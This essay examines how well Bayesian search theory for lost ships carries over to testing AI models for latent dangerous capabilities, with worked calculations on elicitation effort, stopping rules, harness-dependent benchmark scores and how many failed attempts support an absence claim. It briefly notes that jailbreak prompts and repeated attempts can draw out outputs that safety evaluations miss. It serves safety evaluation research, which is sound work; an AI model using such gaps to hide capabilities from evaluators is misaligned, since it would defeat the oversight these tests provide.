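# Where the lost-object analogy fails for latent capabilities of AI models

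## How the search for a lost object works, and how it is applied to AI capabilities

Bayesian search theory is a branch of operations research about how to look for something lost, such as a sunken ship, a downed aircraft or a sailor adrift in a raft. The searcher starts with a map of how likely the object is to be in each place. The searcher then uses the map to work out where to look first, how much a failed search of one place should lower the probability that the object is there, and when to give up. Navies and coastguards have used the theory since the Second World War.

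People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face a similar problem. A capability is, roughly, something a model reliably succeeds at under stated conditions, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software when given a terminal and an hour. Because no model comes with a list of its capabilities, evaluators try different prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training to bring out its best performance. This is called elicitation, and evaluators often find nothing. The capability may then be absent, or it may be latent, meaning that the model has not shown it under the conditions tried so far. For ships, search theory gives an exact answer to how strongly a failed search counts as evidence that the object is absent. Whether that answer carries over to AI models depends on assumptions about lost objects that are easy to overlook because they are so natural at sea.

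### The theory at sea

Search theory grew out of submarine hunting in the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group worked out how quickly a ship or aircraft can search an area of sea for a target. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, dates many of the basic concepts to the spring of 1942. Koopman described the results in a confidential 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, and published them openly in the 1950s in a series of three papers. The last, Koopman (1957), covers the same material as the report's third chapter. Lawrence Stone made the theory more complete in a 1975 book, which INFORMS's profile of him, *Search Theory* (2017), calls a classic.

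*Search for a Stationary Target* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) starts from a prior and a detection function. The prior is the searcher's belief, before looking, about where the object is. The searcher divides the seabed into cells and gives each cell i a probability p_i that the object lies there, so that the p_i add up to 1.

The detection function is the probability of finding the object in a cell, given that it is there, after spending an amount of effort z on that cell. Effort can be ship hours, miles of track or anything else that the searcher has to ration. Koopman used the function 1 − exp(−Kz), where K measures how good the sensor is. If one chooses the unit of effort so that K equals 1, this becomes

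1 − exp(−z).

One unit of effort then has a 0.63 probability of finding an object that is present, two units 0.86 and three units 0.95. This exponential form assumes that the searcher moves over the cell at random, with no memory of where they have been, so each further unit of effort has the same chance of success as the last, provided the object is there and still unfound. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential form fairly realistic for many military uses but a poor fit for others, and extended the theory to cover other forms.

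Now suppose the searcher has spent z_i on each cell and found nothing. By Bayes' rule the new probability for cell i, its posterior, is

P_i = p_i exp(−z_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(−z_j).

The numerator is the chance that the object was in cell i and the searcher missed it. The denominator is the overall chance of missing it. After a failed search, the probability falls for cells that were searched and rises for cells that were not, although no one has learned anything directly about the unsearched cells.

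After a failed search, the probability left in each area must be divided by the total left to give the chance that the object is there, a step that is easy to forget. *The Theory of Search* (U.S. Coast Guard, 1996) gives an example in which an area has a 60% chance of holding the object, a search would find it there 75% of the time, and the search fails. The area is then given a probability of 15% (0.60 × 0.25). That figure is useful for ranking areas and tracking how much probability the search has used up, but it is too low as a statement of belief. The other areas still hold 40%, so the total left is 55%, and the searched area's share of that is 27%.

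A little more effort in cell i raises the overall chance of detection at the rate p_i exp(−z_i), so the searcher puts effort into the cell where that rate is highest. Searching the cell lowers its rate until it equals the second highest, after which the searcher divides effort between the two cells, then among three, and so on. When the available effort runs out, every cell that has been searched has the same value of p_i exp(−z_i), usually written λ, and no unsearched cell has a higher one. Richardson proves with Lagrange multipliers that no other plan using the same total effort has a better chance of success. He also considers an object whose likely positions follow a bell curve around a point. The best plan then covers a disc around the point, which widens as effort increases, while the searchers keep going back over the middle. For stationary objects, such plans are often the best possible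 at every moment of the search, so the searcher doesn't need to know in advance how much effort will be available.

The best-known use of this method is the search for USS *Scorpion*, a nuclear submarine that the US Navy lost in May 1968. John Craven, who ran the analysis, and a retired submarine captain described ways in which the boat might have sunk. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the prior came from nine such scenarios, each weighted by its credibility, and that analysts on the scene kept updating the map during the search. The sonar was poor, and the only sensor that worked well was a camera with a short range. In October the team found the wreck within 260 yards of the cell that the original map had rated most likely (INFORMS gives 200 yards). The prior was therefore nearly right from the start, and much of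 the difficulty was in detection.

The nine weights were opinions, because nobody had a run of similar sinkings from which to compute frequencies. According to INFORMS, Koopman objected to subjective probabilities of this kind, while Stone thought the theory was hard to apply without them. Anyone who puts a number on the chance that an AI model has a hidden capability is accepting subjective probabilities, as Stone did.

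### When to stop

Search costs money, and at some point the searcher should go home. Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, gives a condition for when. Let P_i be the probability, after all the failures so far, that the object is in cell i. Let α_i be the rate at which effort finds it if it is there, R the value of finding it, and c_i the cost of a unit of effort. If a find is worth the same wherever it happens, the searcher should stop when

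α_i P_i R < c_i for every cell i.

In words: stop once the next unit of effort, wherever it goes, costs more than the find it might produce is worth on average.

The rule can fail without the proviso about equal value. Iida gives an example with two cells in which a find in one is worth two and a half times as much as a find in the other. The higher of the two ratios of expected reward to cost is 0.978 at the outset, so under the rule as written the search would never start. Yet a search that starts in the less valuable cell and later covers both has an expected reward greater than its expected cost. Failures in the less valuable cell raise the probability that the object is in the more valuable one, and a searcher who looks only one step ahead does not take this into account.

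Iida also assumes that the object is in one of the cells. This is reasonable for a submarine, which has to be somewhere. But it oddly implies that the search should never stop if a find is valuable enough, because each failure only moves probability from one cell to another. Rescue planners cannot always make this assumption. The U.S. Coast Guard points out that an alert may come from someone's worry about an accident that never happened.

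The remedy is to give "nothing to find" a probability of its own. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hunt through records for a missing instruction before they bother a human, has the formula in its simplest form. If the thing exists with probability p, and each attempt finds it with probability α if it does, then after k failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

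p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − α)^k).

As long as p is below 1, this falls towards zero as failures accumulate, and eventually another attempt is not worthwhile. The same holds with many cells. An evaluator needs this version of the theory because a capability, unlike a submarine, may not exist.

### From cells of seabed to elicitation methods

The theory can be applied to an AI model by treating elicitation methods, such as prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, as the places to search. Prompting means wording the request differently, adding examples, or asking many times. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of material. Once methods are treated as places, the theory's other terms have counterparts too.

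| Search at sea | Elicitation |
|---|---|
| The wreck | A latent capability |
| A cell of the seabed | An elicitation method |
| Prior over cells | Probability that the capability is present, divided among the methods that might reveal it |
| Ship hours | Tokens, attempts and staff time |
| Detection function | Chance that a method reveals the capability, if it is one that this method can reveal, for a given effort |
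| A sweep that finds nothing | An evaluation on which the model does not succeed |
| Probability that the wreck is there after all | Residual probability: the chance that the capability is present although the search found nothing |
| Value of finding the wreck | Loss averted by finding the capability before release |

The last row has a counterpart in how developers describe the risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that if a developer releases a model widely without much elicitation, someone may later discover a technique which shows that the safeguards were too weak. It says evaluators should look for what the model could do with about as much prompting, fine-tuning and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. But it concedes that some further improvement is always possible, that there is no clear limit to how much elicitation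 evaluators should do, and that the right amount remains an open question. The lost-object analogy is attractive mainly because it offers a stopping rule, which is supposed to settle that question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any testing, an evaluator believes there is a 0.30 probability that a model has some dangerous capability. If the capability is present, exactly one method would reveal it, just as a wreck lies in exactly one cell. The evaluator gives prompting a weight of 0.5, a scaffold 0.3 and fine-tuning 0.2. The detection function for each method is 1 − exp(−z), where z is the effort spent on that method, and the budget is two units of effort. If the capability is absent, every search fails.

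Write z_1, z_2 and z_3 for the effort on prompting, scaffold and fine-tuning. If the capability is present, the search misses it with probability

M = 0.5 exp(−z_1) + 0.3 exp(−z_2) + 0.2 exp(−z_3),

and after a failure the residual probability is

0.30 M / (0.30 M + 0.70).

Suppose the evaluator spends both units on prompting, the easiest method to set up. Then exp(−2) is 0.135, so M = 0.068 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.568. The residual probability is 0.1703 / 0.8703, or 0.196. Two units of unsuccessful effort have lowered the probability from 30% to just under 20%. If prompting had been the only way to elicit the capability, the same effort would have lowered it to 5.5%.

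The search offers limited reassurance because the evaluator did not try some methods. The probability that the model has the capability but needs a scaffold to show it rose from 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 before the search to 0.103 afterwards.

For the best split, the rule is to equalise the three terms of M. Set each equal to λ:

0.5 exp(−z_1) = 0.3 exp(−z_2) = 0.2 exp(−z_3) = λ.

Solving for the efforts gives z_1 = ln(0.5/λ), z_2 = ln(0.3/λ) and z_3 = ln(0.2/λ). These must add up to 2, so ln(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2) − 3 ln λ = 2, which makes λ about 0.160. The efforts are about 1.14 units for prompting, 0.63 for the scaffold and 0.23 for fine-tuning. M is now three times λ, or 0.479, and the residual probability is 0.1436 / 0.8436, or 0.170.

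The evaluator would start with prompting alone, add the scaffold after about half a unit, and begin fine-tuning after about 1.3 units in total.

The gap between 0.196 and 0.170 is small, but prompting alone cannot close it. If an evaluator only prompts, the first term of M approaches zero while the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2, so the residual probability never falls below 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176. Two units in the right places therefore lower the residual probability further than unlimited prompting would.

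A failure of even the better search is weak evidence that the capability is absent, since it only roughly halves the odds that it is present, from 3:7 to about 1:5. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the general claim that a failure to elicit a capability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence that the model lacks it. The calculation supports this at two units of effort, but at eight units a failure would be strong evidence, because the probability that the capability is present would fall below 3%. The paper's deeper objection is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they are eliciting a capability as well as possible. In the terms used here, nobody knows the detection function, so nobody can say how much a failure after eight units of effort should lower the probability that the capability is present.

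When to stop searching depends on L, the loss the evaluator averts by finding the capability before release, and c, the cost of a unit of effort, which is the same for all three methods. After the two well-placed units have failed, further effort finds the capability at a rate of 0.30 × 0.160 / 0.844, or 0.057 per unit. Continuing is worthwhile if 0.057 L is more than c, which means L must be more than about 18 times c. If L is 20 times c, the evaluator stops at about 2.45 units, with a residual probability of 0.15. If L is 100 times c, the search runs to 7.7 units and the residual probability falls to 0.03. Once all three methods are in use, the search always stops at a residual probability of 3c/L, and the prior affects only how long it takes to get there.

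So an evaluator can be right to stop testing even when there is still a 15% chance that the model has the capability. The stopping rule only compares the benefit of one more unit of testing with its cost. Whether 15% is low enough to release the model is a separate decision, which a developer skips by treating the end of testing as permission to release.

A related formal model exists for dangerous-capability testing, although it does not use search theory. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put danger on a single scale, y. A model has a hidden true level y_t, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects. A function r(y), the test sensitivity, measures how well the tests cover each level. If the model has passed a danger threshold y*, the tests miss this with probability

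exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

This is again exp(−z), with accumulated test sensitivity in place of effort. In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The weaker set misses the crossing with a probability of just under 0.1. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, the weaker set misses it with probability 0.4 and the stronger set with probability about 0.1. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets miss it with a probability of more than 0.8.

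Bova and colleagues reason from a true level of danger to the chance of overlooking it. An evaluator with a clean test result has to reason in the opposite direction, which requires a prior that their model does not contain. Both approaches also rely on a quantity that is hard to infer from real evaluations. Bova and colleagues admit this about test sensitivity, and it is also true of the 1 − exp(−z) in the example above.

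### Six assumptions about lost objects

The formulas, and with them the 0.170, depend on six assumptions. For a wreck on the seabed they are mostly true, or close enough.

1. The object is in one place, whoever looks for it. *Scorpion* lay at the same spot for the *Mizar*'s camera as it would have for any other ship's sonar. In the example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1 only because one method, and no other, would reveal the capability.

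2. The object is either there or not, and the searcher can recognise a find. Recognition can take work even at sea. The Coast Guard describes an iceberg patrol whose radar also picks up ships, so that the operators have to compute each contact's course and speed to tell which is which. Still, each contact is one or the other.

3. The searcher knows the detection function, and looking does not create the object. A navy can measure how often a sonar picks up a target at a given distance. And no sonar pass has ever put a submarine on the seabed.

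4. The searcher has a complete list of places. Coast Guard planners begin by drawing an area large enough to contain every possible location, and if a thorough search of the likely parts turns up nothing, they take it as a hint that they may be looking in the wrong place.

5. The object stays put, or moves by a law that the searcher knows. A raft drifts with wind and current, and planners can simulate both; there is a well-developed theory of search for moving targets.

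6. The object does not react to the search. A wreck has no idea that anyone is looking for it.

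## A capability depends on conditions and has no single location

Unlike two crews who disagree about where a wreck lies, two evaluators who disagree about whether an AI model is able to do something can both be right if they tested it under different conditions.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a person to be able to do something. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies that work to AI models. Its running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester hands him vases that the tester already knows to be real or forged. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict is correct. For a model that is supposed to add two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is the right sum.

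A tester has to put a pair of numbers into words before a language model can process it. The tester also has to decide whether to include worked examples, how to sample text from the model, and which tools to connect. Harding and Sharadin call these choices background conditions. Kevin's background conditions are the lighting in the room, the time he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up.

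The crudest test uses one query under one set of conditions, and its result can mislead whether the model succeeds or fails. A success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given answer, but hardly anyone would say it can do the task. So to count as capable, a model has to succeed reliably over a range of queries, though how reliably is a further choice.

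A failure can mislead too, since Kevin may do badly in a dark room without having lost his ability to judge vases. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Language models' performance depends heavily on background conditions. It improves on many tasks when the prompt contains worked examples or has the model reason step by step. Jailbreak prompts get answers from models that normally refuse. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which a different way of splitting text into tokens significantly raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles. It would be odd to say that the model gained a new ability each time.

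This suggests a definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis and take to be what most practitioners have in mind:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X across queries.*

They think this is too broad. Suppose a tester instructs a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it has not added anything. The tester could get a perfect score from a model that cannot add by writing the right answer into every prompt. In practice, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts such as counting shared words. GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known dataset of causes and effects.

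Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, *if* its output is best explained by its being directed at X, *then* it succeeds at X. Their shorthand is that the model would succeed if it "tried", though they don't claim that it has intentions. They also propose a test for trying. The output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when a detail that doesn't matter changes, such as "What is 23 + 34?" becoming "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that follows an instruction to output 57 fails the first half of this test. A model that follows an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even if it happens to output 57.

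The test has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the tester has almost no irrelevant details to vary. The definition could also, strangely, count a model as capable when it never tries under any conditions, since it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. But the account works well for ordinary prompting failures and flukes, and it is more exact than the usual talk of what a model "can do".

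### What "it is not there" means

Both definitions begin with "there is some set of background conditions". An evaluator who finds one such set has therefore shown that the model has the capability, provided the success was not a coincidence, but one who finds none has learned only about the sets they tried. Harding and Sharadin do not address this gap in their protocol. The evaluator tests the model under "several" sets of conditions and concludes that it lacks the ability if there is no set in which it succeeds. That conclusion follows only if the evaluator tried every set that matters.

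So a claim that a model lacks a capability is neither true nor false until someone states the range of conditions it covers. Call this range R. It contains every combination of prompt, sampling, tools and other conditions that the evaluator cares about. A model has a capability relative to R if at least one set of conditions in R makes it succeed reliably and not by coincidence. The capability is latent if the model has it relative to R but hasn't shown it under the conditions in R that evaluators have tried. Almost any capability is absent if R is narrow enough, whereas if R includes prompts that contain the answers, almost any capability is present unless the evaluator applies something like the test for trying.

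Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks that ability as deployed. If an evaluator tests through the filter and reports that the ability is absent, the report is right about users of the website but badly wrong about someone who steals the model and runs it without the filter.

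The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, with no mention of conditions. But it warns that success on a test depends heavily on the examples chosen and on how the user asks, which makes it especially hard to be sure that a capability is absent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) makes the more general point that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to a particular dataset and problem. Any larger conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state and defend. When a test finds no dangerous capability, the extra assumption is that the conditions tried are a good guide to the rest of R. A navy that sweeps a cell doesn't need this assumption, because the result holds for every other ship too.

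### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the model and what counts as a condition. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the software that cuts text into tokens, the sampling method, any hidden instructions from the developer and any tools.

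Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between a model and its conditions is largely a convention, and they offer a rule for drawing it, which they call the fixed point perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and as a condition if evaluators vary it. Under this rule, a sufficiently elaborate scaffold, which chains many calls to the model together, is better seen as making a new model. Fine-tuning always makes a new model, because it differs from the original training only in degree. They still allow that fine-tuning gives indirect evidence about the original model. If a small amount is enough to make the model succeed, the ability was probably there before.

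Changing what counts as "the model" changes the probability that it has the capability, even if nobody runs another test. In the worked example, two units of failed prompting left a residual probability of 0.196. This is the sum of the probabilities that prompting alone would still reveal the capability (0.023), that it takes a scaffold (0.103), and that it takes fine-tuning (0.069). If "the model" means the core function with only prompts around it, the probability that it has the capability is about 2%. If a model with a scaffold still counts as the same model, the probability is about 13%, and if a fine-tuned one does too, it is about 20%. Three evaluators could report these different numbers from the same results because they define the model differently, without disagreeing about any fact.

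*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns Harding and Sharadin's distinction into advice on reporting. It says an evaluation should state the system's identity conditions, such as its name, version and whether it is fine-tuned, and separately its operational context, such as the form of access, settings, tools and budget. Readers would then know which of the three numbers they were looking at, though this would not tell a developer which one to act on.

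### One model, two scores

A case from September 2026 shows how much conditions can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results under two harnesses, which are the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and a feature called compaction condenses the history when the conversation grows long.

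The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the Provider Adapter scored at least 35 points higher at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
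| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. More effort did not make up for the wrong conditions. The Standard run that scored 62.7% also cost more, at about $26,000, than the adapter run that scored 99.9%, at about $19,000. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness would have concluded, after an expensive search, that Astra could not score above 90%.

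OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, where its staff examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so poorly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same kind of gap.

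Of Astra's two figures, the 99.9% establishes that it can play these games on either of the definitions above, unless the success was a coincidence. There is little reason to think it was, since the adapter gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, not the solutions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents only this figure and says that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

The 62.7% is still a correct measurement of how Astra performs under the Standard harness, the minimal interface ARC Prize uses to compare models. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, and plans to report both scores. TNW admits that its launch coverage mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came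 from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

Harding and Sharadin would object even to the like-for-like comparison, because the same conditions can hinder one model more than another, just as dim light can hinder one vase expert more than another. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best. The better approach depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should use Harding and Sharadin's, because people who want to misuse a model will not restrict themselves to a neutral interface.

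ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code. It says those results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Separating the model from its tools is sensible for comparing models with people, but it would be wrong for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, since an attacker will certainly have a code interpreter.

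### Other accounts of capability

One might hope that a different definition would give a capability a fixed location after all. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, discuss several candidates that come from the testing of people. In the simplest, the score on question i is

θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i,

where θ_i is the model's capability on that question, s(x_i) is the shift due to the particular phrasing x_i, and ε_i is random error. To recover θ_i, one has to assume that the shifts average out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing the question. The capability is then an average over conditions, whereas for Harding and Sharadin one good set of conditions is enough. If a model succeeds under one phrasing in a hundred, its average is close to zero, and yet it has the capability. The average is the better guide to what an ordinary user will get.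 A determined attacker can try phrasings until one works, so for dangerous capabilities the existence of that one phrasing matters more.

Jo and Wilson do not claim that any theory is the correct one. They applied four of them to seven open-source models on eight tasks, and the theories sometimes led to different readings of the same answers. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but its estimated ability under item response theory, which gives more credit for harder questions, was lower on the task with easier questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an approach that goes further, in which some researchers treat capabilities as hidden variables and infer them from the scores of many systems on many tests. Such a capability has a position on a statistical scale, but that position can change if the researchers pick a different statistical model.

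*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability more strictly, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Under this definition, Astra has two capabilities, one per harness, and the question of which is real does not arise. But the definition leaves no room for a latent capability, so there is nothing to search for. It also doesn't address what will happen outside the protocol, which is what worries the evaluator.

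The lost-object analogy works best if we define a capability as a function that the network implements internally. By that definition, a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, even if no prompt ever activates that circuit. Like a wreck, the circuit would be in the same place for every evaluator. Evaluators could call it absent without specifying a range of prompts, and its absence might also be better evidence of what light fine-tuning could bring out. But the methods for finding circuits still have technical problems that limit their use. I also doubt that a perfect map of the circuits would be enough, because Astra's network was the same under both harnesses. It had the same circuits when it scored 62.7% as when it scored 99.9%, and the difference came from what the software passed back to it between moves.

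### Sets of conditions as places

A defender of the analogy can reply that search theory requires only a list of places, a prior over them and a detection function, and that the places can be sets of conditions instead of physical locations. Each combination of prompt, sampling and tools is then a cell, and the evaluator searches R cell by cell.

This repairs much of the analogy. "Not there" now means that no cell in R reveals the capability. Bayes' rule works as before, and a failed search under some conditions still leaves the others unsearched. But the cells differ from cells of seabed in two ways that affect the calculation.

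The first difference is that they overlap. A wreck in one cell is not in the next, while a capability that shows up with one prompt will often show up with many others, and with a scaffold too. Suppose, in the worked example, that a scaffold can reveal everything that prompting can, since a scaffold also prompts the model. The capability still has a 0.5 chance of being one that prompting reveals, a 0.3 chance of needing a scaffold and a 0.2 chance of needing fine-tuning. Effort on the scaffold now counts towards both of the first two cases, so the probability of missing a capability that is present becomes

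M = 0.5 exp(−(z_1 + z_2)) + 0.3 exp(−z_2) + 0.2 exp(−z_3).

The plan that was best before, with 1.14 units on prompting, 0.63 on the scaffold and 0.23 on fine-tuning, now gives M = 0.404 and a residual probability of 0.148. An evaluator who overlooked the overlap would overestimate that probability at 0.170. Keeping the old plan is the larger error, because it puts more than half the budget into prompting, and the scaffold now does everything prompting does for the same effort. The best plan drops prompting and puts 1.69 units into the scaffold and 0.31 into fine-tuning, which lowers M to 0.294 and the residual probability to 0.112.

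Overlap helps the evaluator here only because the calculation treats each attempt with the scaffold as an independent chance to find the capability. If the scaffold fails for the same reason that the prompts failed, the second failure adds little evidence, and the residual probability should be higher than 0.112. Overlap also means that a developer who blocks the one prompt that revealed a capability has not blocked the other prompts that can elicit it, whereas a wreck is gone from the seabed once a salvage crew has raised it.

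The other difference is that sets of conditions have no natural unit of area. A planner who knows nothing about where a ship sank can spread the probability evenly over the map, because a square mile is the same size however the grid is drawn. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 0.30 probability that a model has a capability and, with no idea which method would elicit it, divides that probability equally among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning. If unlimited prompting fails, the remaining probability is 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22. A colleague lists plain prompts, prompts with worked examples and prompts for step-by-step reasoning as separate methods, and divides the same 0.30 equally among five methods. If unlimited use of all three kinds of prompt fails, the remaining probability is 0.12 / 0.82, or 0.15. The tests and results are the same, and the estimates differ only because the evaluators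 listed the methods differently.

Jo and Wilson face the same problem in measurement. Averaging over natural phrasings requires knowing how common each phrasing is, and they concede that nobody knows this distribution. Benchmarks usually contain a single phrasing of each question, often written by the same few people. Generating more phrasings helps, but the evaluator must again choose how to generate them. Without some such distribution, an evaluator who has tried a thousand prompts cannot say whether they have covered most of R or hardly any of it.

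## Capabilities come in degrees, so finding one is a matter of a threshold

Even with a fixed prompt, scaffold and budget, a model will often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A sonar can also miss a wreck on one pass and detect it on another, but the wreck is fully present both times, so the inconsistency comes from the sonar. With a model, the inconsistency is part of the capability the evaluator is looking for.

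A claim about a capability needs several numbers, such as a success rate, a level of difficulty and a token limit. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI chose both the 80% success rate and the token limit. It kept the limit low so that it could compare models over time, and it says that this understates what the newest models can do.

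Asking whether a model has a capability means asking whether its success rate is above a stated level, on tasks of a given difficulty and within a given budget. Harding and Sharadin could leave open how often a model must succeed to count as succeeding "reliably". An evaluator who wants to report that a capability is absent has to specify this, because however many times the model fails, some success rate above zero would make those failures unsurprising.

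### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 300 attempts, this probability is 5% when p is 0.99%. After 300 failures, the evaluator can therefore give about 1% as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. For other values of n, the bound is approximately 3/n.

The bound means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would fail all 300 attempts at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. To calculate a residual probability, the evaluator needs a prior, just as a navy does.

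Evaluators can easily miss lower success rates. If a model succeeds 0.5% of the time, 300 attempts will produce no successes 22% of the time (0.995^300). With 1,000 attempts, there will be at least one success 99% of the time.

The strength of a clean record as evidence depends heavily on the threshold. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 harmful requests on which a model produces no harmful output. That result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful output is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Even 100,000 attempts with no harmful output would shift the odds between a rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that rate by less than a factor of two. The scoring rule also helps set the threshold because, as Kaur points out, a judge who counts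 borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate of harmful output.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns the reasoning into a one-sided test. Someone first sets a threshold success rate, p_0. The evaluator then makes n independent attempts and concludes that the true rate is below p_0 only if a model with a rate of exactly p_0 would rarely succeed so few times. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, this takes 299 attempts if none succeeds, or 473 if the plan allows one success. Fifty attempts can't establish absence at this threshold even if all of them fail, because a model with a 1% rate would fail all fifty with probability 61%.

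Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluations were too weak to support those claims, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities.

An evaluator who plans 299 attempts, sees one success and decides to continue to 473 breaks the guarantee, because they give themselves two chances to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks after every attempt how much better the record fits a low rate than p_0, and stops when the difference is decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. At a threshold of 1%, every valid test needs at least 299 attempts, even if all of them fail, so the saving is relative to longer plans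 that allow for an occasional success.

They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% risk of error by ten, so the evaluator needs 528 straight failures for each.

### The user's attempts are part of the target

Even with a 1% upper bound on the success rate, a user may succeed by trying many times. If the true rate is at that bound, a user has an even chance of at least one success after about 70 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. The evaluator's 300 failures are therefore weak evidence that a user who can make 300 attempts will also fail.

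The definition of the target should therefore include the number of attempts a user will make. Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that a user with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.005%, and showing this takes about 58,000 failed attempts in a row. However many attempts the user makes, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many, all of them failures. If a 50% chance of misuse were tolerable, the evaluator would need a little over 4 times as many.

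This also fits the definition of a capability as something that a model *reliably* succeeds at. A model that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts is unreliable, but given 1,000 attempts, it succeeds at least once 99% of the time. There has to be some limit on attempts, because UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, would eventually write anything.

Repetition helps only if the user can recognise a success. A user can easily check whether an attack on software works, but a wrong recipe for a poison may look just like a right one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, resubmission raised the share of questions solved by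 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback made little difference on other tests.

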